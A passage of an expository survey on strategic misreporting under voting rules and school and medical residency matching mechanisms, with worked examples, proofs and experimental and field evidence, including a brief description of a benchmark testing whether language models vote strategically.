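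The networks also learned to gain from false votes under Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores and is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. The experiment had at most six candidates, so that hardness gave little protection. A network's failure to learn a useful false vote is weaker evidence than a success, since a better learner might find one. The experiment also had only one strategic voter per election, so it can't show what happens when everybody tries to manipulate.

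Another question is whether a language model can work out a ballot that gets it a better result from a description of the election, without training on that rule. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 600 elections that have five voters and three, four or five candidates, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland. The model is given its own ranking, all the other ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking order, so it faces the easiest of Gwen's situations, in which she knows every vote.

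A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved candidates, and records which ones would give the model a better winner than an honest vote. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the elections, so the benchmark can distinguish a model that finds a useful lie from one that lies when it has nothing to gain. Each model receives four versions of the instructions, which tell it to vote honestly, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert on voting. The plan is to collect 9,600 responses from four models.

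The paper contains the design and some baselines, but no results for language models. A ballot chosen at random improves the result in 22 percent of the elections where a profitable lie exists. The rate is 13 percent under Borda and 30 percent under instant runoff, so a language model that found a profitable ballot in a quarter of the instant-runoff elections would do worse than chance. The neural networks' results seem to rank the rules in the opposite order, but the two experiments measure different things. The random ballots show how many of the possible lies work in small elections selected because at least one does, while the networks had to decide when and how to lie with incomplete information.

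## Assigning students to schools and doctors to hospitals: what applicants detect in practice

School districts and medical training programmes ask applicants to rank the places on offer, then apply a decision rule to all the rankings. The applicants are the agents, and each applicant's type is her true ranking. As in an election, no money changes hands. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that agents may rank the possible decisions in any order, and that assumption fails here. An applicant cares only about her own place, so she is indifferent between any two assignments that give her the same one. Strategy-proof rules without a dictator can therefore exist.

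Each school also has a priority order over the students, which may depend on siblings, distance, test scores or a lottery. The district sets these orders, so the schools report nothing. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, define efficiency as Pareto efficiency for the students alone. A student has justified envy if she prefers a school to her own and that school has admitted somebody with a lower priority there. An assignment is stable if no student has justified envy, would rather have an unfilled seat, or would rather have no place at all.

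### Immediate acceptance

Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are schools with one seat each. Hugo and Ines rank Ash first, Birch second and Cedar third. Jan ranks Birch first, Ash second and Cedar third. At Ash, Hugo has the highest priority, followed by Ines and then Jan. At Birch, the order is Ines, Jan, Hugo. Cedar takes whoever is left.

Boston used a rule called immediate acceptance, or the Boston mechanism, until 2005. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, describe its steps:

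1. Each school considers only the students who ranked it first and gives them its seats in order of priority. These places are final.
2. Each school with seats left considers the students who ranked it second and still have no place, again in order of priority.
3. The rule continues with third choices, fourth choices and so on.

If everybody ranks the schools honestly, Hugo gets Ash and Jan gets Birch in the first step. Ines has the highest priority at Birch, but it is her second choice and is full by the time the rule considers it, so she gets Cedar. If she ranks Birch first, it admits her instead of Jan.

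Ines can tell in advance that ranking Birch first guarantees her a place there, whatever Hugo and Jan report, because nobody has a higher priority at Birch than she does. An honest ranking can leave her at Cedar. The lie therefore has a better worst case than the truth, which makes it an obvious manipulation. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (Troyan, 2022) cites immediate acceptance as a standard example of an obviously manipulable rule. In general, a student is guaranteed a place at a school by ranking it first if fewer students have a higher priority there than it has seats, and she needs only those two numbers to check.

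Ines can't tell from the guarantee whether the lie will help her. If Hugo ranks Birch first, she gets Ash, her favourite, by reporting honestly, and the lie would lose her that place. To know that lying is better, she would have to know that Hugo will rank Ash first and Jan will rank Birch first.

### What Boston's families did

Boston assigned more than 75,000 students in this way between 1999 and 2005. In its school guide, the city advised parents who wanted a better chance at their "first choice" to consider less popular schools. About 180 parents in the city's west zone met regularly to discuss the process. In its October 2003 minutes, the group recommended ranking either an undersubscribed school first, or a popular school first and a less popular one second as a safe option.

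Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked for such strategies in the applications for 2001–02. The Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school, was the first choice of 151 families and the second choice of only 45. The Quincy was the first choice of 187 and the second choice of 35. Both schools filled up with first-choice applicants, so ranking them second was useless, and most families seem to have understood this. Some of the drop could reflect true preferences, which nobody observed, but other schools in the same zones showed no such gap.

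Many families did not see the problem. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats and 618 first-choice applicants, yet 536 students ranked it second and 388 ranked it third. None of those 924 choices could succeed. Nearly 20 percent of the city's applicants ranked oversubscribed schools first and second, and 27 percent of these students got no school on their list.

The official statistics showed that between 77 and 86 percent of students in the main entry grades received the school they had listed first, but did not show that some of them had listed it because they expected to get in.

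Honest families could also lose places to strategic ones. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, model a district in which some students always rank schools honestly and strategic students choose the best reply to everyone else's reports. They prove that the equilibrium assignments are exactly the stable assignments of a modified district, in which honest students lose their priority to strategic ones at every school except their first choice.

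Suppose that Jan's sister attends Ash, which puts him ahead of Hugo and Ines there, but he prefers Birch and honestly ranks it first. Ines, who is strategic, also ranks Birch first and gets it. Hugo gets Ash, and Jan ends up at Cedar. If Jan were strategic too, he would rank Ash first and get it, and Hugo would end up at Cedar. Hugo therefore benefits from Jan's honesty. Such benefits may explain why the leader of the west zone parents' group spoke against changing the rule.

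This result depends on strict priorities. Most districts sort students into a few broad classes and draw lots within them. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large random markets of this kind, many honest students prefer immediate acceptance to the rule that replaced it, while many strategic students prefer the replacement. Under immediate acceptance, an honest student who strongly prefers a popular school competes for it only with others who ranked it first, whereas under the replacement she also competes with students whom other schools have rejected.

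### Deferred acceptance

In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for student-proposing deferred acceptance, a rule that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had studied in 1962. It differs from immediate acceptance in that no place is final until the end:

1. Each student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the others.
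2. Each rejected student applies to her next choice. Each school compares the new applicants with those it already holds, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the others.
3. When no school rejects anybody, the provisional places become final.

With the original priorities, before Jan's sister went to Ash, honest rankings lead to these rounds:

| Round | New applications | Rejection |
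|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hugo and Ines to Ash, Jan to Birch | Ash rejects Ines |
| 2 | Ines to Birch | Birch rejects Jan |
| 3 | Jan to Ash | Ash rejects Jan |
| 4 | Jan to Cedar | none |

Ines gets Birch with an honest ranking. Applying to Ash first doesn't hurt her chances at Birch, because Birch has accepted Jan only provisionally when she applies there.

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the students. The proof uses two known facts. Deferred acceptance gives each student the best school she gets in any stable assignment, and every stable assignment places the same students. Students may leave schools off their lists, and a student rejected by every school on her list gets no place. Suppose some lie gets Ines a school $s$ that she prefers to what an honest ranking gives her.

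1. The assignment after the lie is stable for the reported rankings. It stays stable if Ines lists only $s$, because a shorter list gives her fewer schools to envy. With that one-school list, then, she has a place in every stable assignment.
2. Now let her report her true ranking but cut it off after $s$. If she got a place, it would be at $s$ or better, and the assignment would also be stable for her full true ranking. An honest ranking would then have got her something at least as good as $s$. It didn't, so she gets no place.
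3. The assignment in step 2 is also stable if she lists only $s$, and it leaves her without a place. This contradicts step 1.

A parent who doesn't know this theorem will find it hard to discover. If Jan ranks the schools honestly, he may end up at Cedar, while ranking Ash first might get him into Ash. So comparing best and worst cases doesn't show him that he should be honest. It also gives him no reason to lie, since no false ranking has a better best case or a better worst case than the truth.

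The theorem also requires that students can list as many schools as they like, but Boston had limited them to five. If the limit in the example were two, an honest Jan would list Birch and Ash, both would reject him, and he would have no place. He would do better to list Birch and Cedar.

### A mistaken promise to medical students

Which side proposes also matters. In the early 1950s the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs, now the National Resident Matching Program, adopted a rule equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing. According to Li, the programme falsely told students that ranking honestly was best for them.

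Suppose Dr Lee prefers hospital A to hospital B and Dr Mora prefers B to A, but A wants Mora most and B wants Lee most. Each hospital makes an offer to its favourite, so each doctor gets only one offer and ends up at their second choice. If Lee claims that B is unacceptable, B makes its offer to Mora instead. He leaves A for B, and A then makes its offer to Lee.

The lie works only because Mora prefers B. If he preferred A, he would stay there, and Lee would have no job. The programme's claim was wrong, but a student needed to know a good deal about other people's rankings to take advantage of the error. Troyan classifies school-proposing deferred acceptance as manipulable but not obviously manipulable.

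Since 1998 the programme has used a version in which the applicants propose, with adjustments for couples who want jobs near each other, which make it not exactly strategy-proof. In simulations on five years of data, between 0 and 9 of the 20,000 to 25,000 applicants each year could have gained by misreporting, or about 1 in 10,000.

### Better schools at the expense of priorities

Deferred acceptance can be inefficient for students. Suppose Jan's sister attends Ash, so that the priority order there is Jan, Hugo, Ines, and everyone ranks schools honestly. Ash first keeps Hugo and rejects Ines. She applies to Birch and displaces Jan, who applies to Ash and displaces Hugo. Birch rejects Hugo too, and he goes to Cedar. Ines now has Birch and Jan has Ash, and each prefers the other's school. They could swap without harming anyone, but Hugo would then have justified envy, because his priority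 at Ash is higher than Ines's.

Other rules treat the same honest rankings differently:

| Rule | Hugo | Ines | Jan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance | Ash | Cedar | Birch |
| Deferred acceptance | Cedar | Birch | Ash |
| Top trading cycles | Cedar | Ash | Birch |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Cedar | Ash | Birch |
| Rank-minimising | Ash or Cedar | Cedar or Ash | Birch |

Under top trading cycles, each student points to her favourite school and each school points to the student with the highest priority. Some of them always form a loop. Here Ines points to Ash, Ash to Jan, Jan to Birch and Birch to Ines. Each student in a loop gets the school she points to and leaves, and the procedure repeats with the remaining students and seats. In effect, Ines and Jan trade their priorities.

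This rule is efficient for the students and strategy-proof. If a chain of arrows runs from a school to a student, everybody on the chain stays until she leaves, so she can point to better schools first without losing her chance at that one. The drawback is that Hugo's priority over Ines at Ash has no effect. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proposed this rule and deferred acceptance to Boston, which chose deferred acceptance. Troyan knows of only one school district that has used top trading cycles, New Orleans, which dropped it after a year.

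Onur Kesten's efficiency-adjusted rule, published in 2010, starts from deferred acceptance. *Mechanisms for a dynamic many-to-many school choice problem* (2024) explains how the rule finds applicants who cause inefficiency by applying to schools that will eventually reject them. With their consent, the rule blocks those applications. Hugo's application to Ash gained him nothing and started the chain of rejections that kept Ines and Jan out of their favourite schools. If he agrees to have it blocked, he still goes to Cedar, and Ines and Jan get their first choices.

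Strategy-proofness is the cost of this improvement. As Afacan, Dur and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Deferred Acceptance with Minimal Compromise*, note, students can manipulate any rule that improves on the result of deferred acceptance. A new set of preferences and priorities shows how:

- Ines ranks Ash, Birch, Cedar, as before. Hugo ranks Cedar, Ash, Birch, and Jan ranks Cedar, Birch, Ash.
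- Ash puts Hugo ahead of Ines. Cedar's order is Ines, Jan, Hugo.

If Ines is honest, Cedar takes Jan and rejects Hugo, who then takes Ash from Ines. She goes to Birch, and no improvement is possible. If she instead ranks Cedar second, Ash still rejects her, but she then takes Cedar from Jan, who goes to Birch. Ines, at Cedar, and Hugo, at Ash, now want each other's schools. If everybody has consented, the rule makes the trade, and Ines gets her first choice.

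Ines can't know this from the rule and her own priorities. If Hugo's favourite is Ash, he won't want to trade, and her lie leaves her at Cedar, her last choice, when an honest ranking would have got her Birch. The rule gives every student at least as good a school as some stable assignment does, and Troyan and Morrill proved that no such rule is obviously manipulable. Chen and Möller (2024) showed that the efficiency-adjusted rule is also regret-free, so Ines couldn't tell from the result of an honest ranking that she should have lied.

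### Minimising the average rank

The rank-minimising rule ignores priorities and chooses an assignment that makes the average rank of the students' schools as low as possible. If several assignments tie, it can pick one at random. In the table, Jan gets his first choice, and Hugo and Ines each have an even chance of getting Ash.

Ines might try to change the outcome in her favor by ranking Cedar lower than she truly does. Suppose there is a fourth school, Dogwood, which Hugo, Ines and Jan all rank last, and a fourth student, Kim. Ines can move Cedar down to fourth and Dogwood up to third.

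| Kim's ranking | Ines reports honestly | Ines swaps Cedar and Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| Dogwood first | Ash or Cedar, equally likely | Ash |
| Cedar first, Dogwood last | Ash or Dogwood, equally likely | Dogwood |

In the first row, sending Ines to Cedar now counts as giving her her fourth choice, so the rule gives her Ash and sends Hugo to Cedar. In the second row, somebody has to go to Dogwood. Ines claims it is her third choice, while the others rank it fourth, so the rule sends her there.

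Troyan proves that no student has an obvious manipulation under this rule. In the best case, an honest student gets her first choice, and no lie can improve on that. For the worst case, let $s$ be the first school on her true ranking for which the schools down to and including $s$ have enough seats for all the students. An honest ranking never gives her anything worse than $s$, because one of those schools would then have an empty seat, and moving her into it would lower the average rank. Any false ranking could still give her $s$ or something worse. If all the other students submit the same false ranking, she may get any school in a group that together has room for everyone, and every such group includes $s$ or a school below it on her true ranking.

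Ines can learn from the rule alone that she has a safe option under immediate acceptance, but to lie successfully under the two newer rules, she has to know what particular other students want.

### Contracts and groups

This protection can disappear when a place comes with terms attached. Arribillaga and Pepa Risma (2025) show in *Obvious manipulations in matching with and without contracts* that efficient rules that improve on deferred acceptance can then become obviously manipulable. Arribillaga, Millan and Pepa Risma (2026) give small examples in *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* in which the doctors know what the hospital wants but not what the other doctors want.

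Suppose a hospital has one post. It would most like to hire Dr Lee for nights, then Dr Mora, then Dr Lee for days. Lee will only work days. If she says so, she gets nothing whenever Mora wants the post. If she claims that she would also accept nights as her second choice, and Mora wants the post, the only stable assignment gives Lee the night contract. An efficient rule that improves on the stable assignment for the doctors then moves her to days, because she ranked days higher and the hospital would rather have her on days than nobody. With this lie, she gets the day contract whatever Mora reports. Under ordinary deferred acceptance with the doctors proposing, the same lie would leave her with the night contract whenever Mora wants the post.

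A different problem arises when doctors can hold several contracts. Suppose a hospital will sign only one contract, and it ranks Mora first, then Lee for nights, then Lee for days. Lee would like both of her contracts, but if she can have only one, she prefers days. Suppose Mora declines. If Lee is honest, every stable rule gives her nights, but if she claims she won't work nights, she gets days.

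Arribillaga and colleagues also find conditions under which these problems go away. If no doctor wants more than one contract with the same hospital, deferred acceptance with the doctors proposing has no obvious manipulation. If only one contract is possible between each doctor and each hospital, no rule that does at least as well for the doctors as some stable assignment has an obvious manipulation. Letting applicants state preferences about the terms of a job may therefore give them a safe way to lie that they wouldn't otherwise have.

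Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, find that the test for obvious manipulation can also be too easy to pass. They study people who each own one house and may exchange houses. No single person has an obvious manipulation under any rule that never gives people a house they like less than their own and never leaves two people who would both gain by swapping. If everybody else prefers their own house, a person keeps hers whatever she reports, so no lie improves her worst case. If the owner of her favourite house likes hers best and everybody else prefers their own, an honest report gets her the favourite, so no lie improves her best case.

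Many different rules pass this test, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Doi and colleagues therefore extend it to groups whose members misreport together, judging the best and worst outcomes for the group as a whole. Of the rules just described, only top trading cycles has no obvious group manipulation when people may rank the houses in any order.

### Parents in a laboratory

These results predict which lies people could recognise as profitable. To find out what people do, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026, *Experimental School Choice with Parents*) recruited 324 parents in and around Colchester, England, and assigned 108 to each of three rules: deferred acceptance, the efficiency-adjusted rule with everyone's consent assumed, and the rank-minimising rule. They also ran deferred acceptance with 216 university students.

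Participants competed in groups of 18 for 18 seats at seven schools. Each was given a true ranking through payments that fell from £55 for the best school to £2 for the worst. They saw how many seats each school had, how many others had a higher priority there and how many others liked it best. After a quiz on the rule and a practice round, they ranked the schools once. Comparing each participant's assignment with the one an honest ranking would have produced, with the others' reports held fixed, shows whether a misreport changed the assignment.

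| Parents, in percent unless stated | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked honestly | 26 | 29 | 23 |
| Misreport changed own school | 13 | 27 | 47 |
| Misreport led to a better school | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Misreport led to a worse school | 13 | 27 | 41 |
| Average rank of the school received | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Average rank if all had been honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
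| Had justified envy | 14 | 29 | 51 |

The parents misreported about equally often under all three rules, so they didn't detect which rule was strategy-proof. About 88 percent had passed the quiz, so confusion about the procedure probably doesn't explain this. They misreported in much the same ways under each rule, such as ranking a school lower because it seemed out of reach or ranking a popular one higher.

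These misreports changed the parent's own school about one time in six under deferred acceptance, nearly four in ten under the efficiency-adjusted rule and six in ten under the rank-minimising rule. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the participant in at least one position in the group could have gained by lying. Swapping the first and second schools in the ranking, and also the third and fourth, would have moved that participant from their third choice to their second. Nobody actually gained by lying under this rule. A few people did under the rank-minimising rule, but some of them may have been lucky, because that rule breaks ties at random.

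Participants did better when their own priority guaranteed them a place at their favourite school, as it did in four of the 18 positions. Ranking another school first was then clearly a mistake under deferred acceptance, and only one of 24 parents did so, compared with 16 of 48 students. Parents and students otherwise misreported at similar rates, which suggests that the many earlier experiments with students are a reasonable guide to how often parents misreport, but not to the ways in which they do it.

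Those experiments have consistently found more misreporting under immediate acceptance than under deferred acceptance, in line with the theory of obvious manipulations. But the share of honest rankings under deferred acceptance ranges from 16 percent to over 90 percent across experiments. In an experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, people who played 20 rounds with full information were honest more often under the efficiency-adjusted rule (67 percent) than under deferred acceptance (44 percent), and the efficiency-adjusted rule often produced efficient assignments. Among the Colchester parents, it produced efficient assignments in under 3 percent of simulated markets. Freer and colleagues calculate that this would rise to 72 percent if nine in ten people were honest, so the rule's main advantage, efficiency, depends on honesty that it can't guarantee.

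Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to rank schools honestly. They still got slightly better schools under deferred acceptance, but seemed to get worse ones under the efficiency-adjusted rule. The result for the efficiency-adjusted rule is weaker when scores come from the full test instead of one part of it.

### Medical graduates and scholarships

The residency match is a stronger test of whether people can be taught that honesty is best, because its participants are highly educated, the decision affects their careers, and the programme's website explains that they should rank jobs in their true order of preference. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 American medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their rankings but before they learned the results. Of the 561 whose answers he analysed,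 17 percent said they had not ranked jobs in their true order.

That figure probably overstates how many misunderstood the rule. Only 5 percent said they had chosen their list strategically, and two people said they had made a mistake. Another 11 percent gave other reasons, often a partner's job or a preferred location. Some of them may have ranked honestly but thought that "true preferences" meant only their opinion of the training. Strategic misreporting was more common among men, among students with weaker academic records and in competitive specialties. Among the Colchester participants, by contrast, higher reasoning scores went with less honesty, so ability alone doesn't predict who will misreport.

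An experiment avoids the ambiguity about preferences by assigning them. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task for money immediately after they took part in the real match, and 23 percent misreported. In the real match, about 1 applicant in 10,000 could gain by misreporting, so nearly all strategic lists there must be either harmless or harmful to the people who submit them.

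Researchers usually can't observe such mistakes in real applications, but scholarships make some of them visible. In Israel and Hungary, applicants to degree programmes could list the same programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. Both countries used strategy-proof rules, so nobody could gain by ranking the version without money first, yet some applicants did, even when the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. The Israeli applicants were applying to graduate programmes in psychology, through a system introduced in 2014. Rees-Jones points out that these cases set only a lower limit on misreporting. For example, researchers can't detect the mistake when an applicant leaves her favourite programme off the list.

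Some of these applicants may understand the rule perfectly well. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) suggests that students give up small chances at preferred schools to avoid disappointment. In a standard model of this kind, ranking a school that is worth $v$ more than the alternative, with a chance $p$ of getting in, has an expected benefit of

$$p\,v - \Lambda\,p\,(1-p)\,v,$$

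where $\Lambda$ measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. If $\Lambda$ is 2, a student with a 10 percent chance loses $0.08v$ by ranking the school, because she expects more pain from rejection than pleasure from admission. With a 60 percent chance, she gains $0.12v$. She would leave out the long shots and rank the rest honestly, which fits the evidence that costly misreports are most common among students with low or middling priority who want competitive programmes. The proof that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof assumes that a student cares only about which school she gets, so it doesn't rule out such a ranking, and explaining the rule to her more clearly wouldn't change it.
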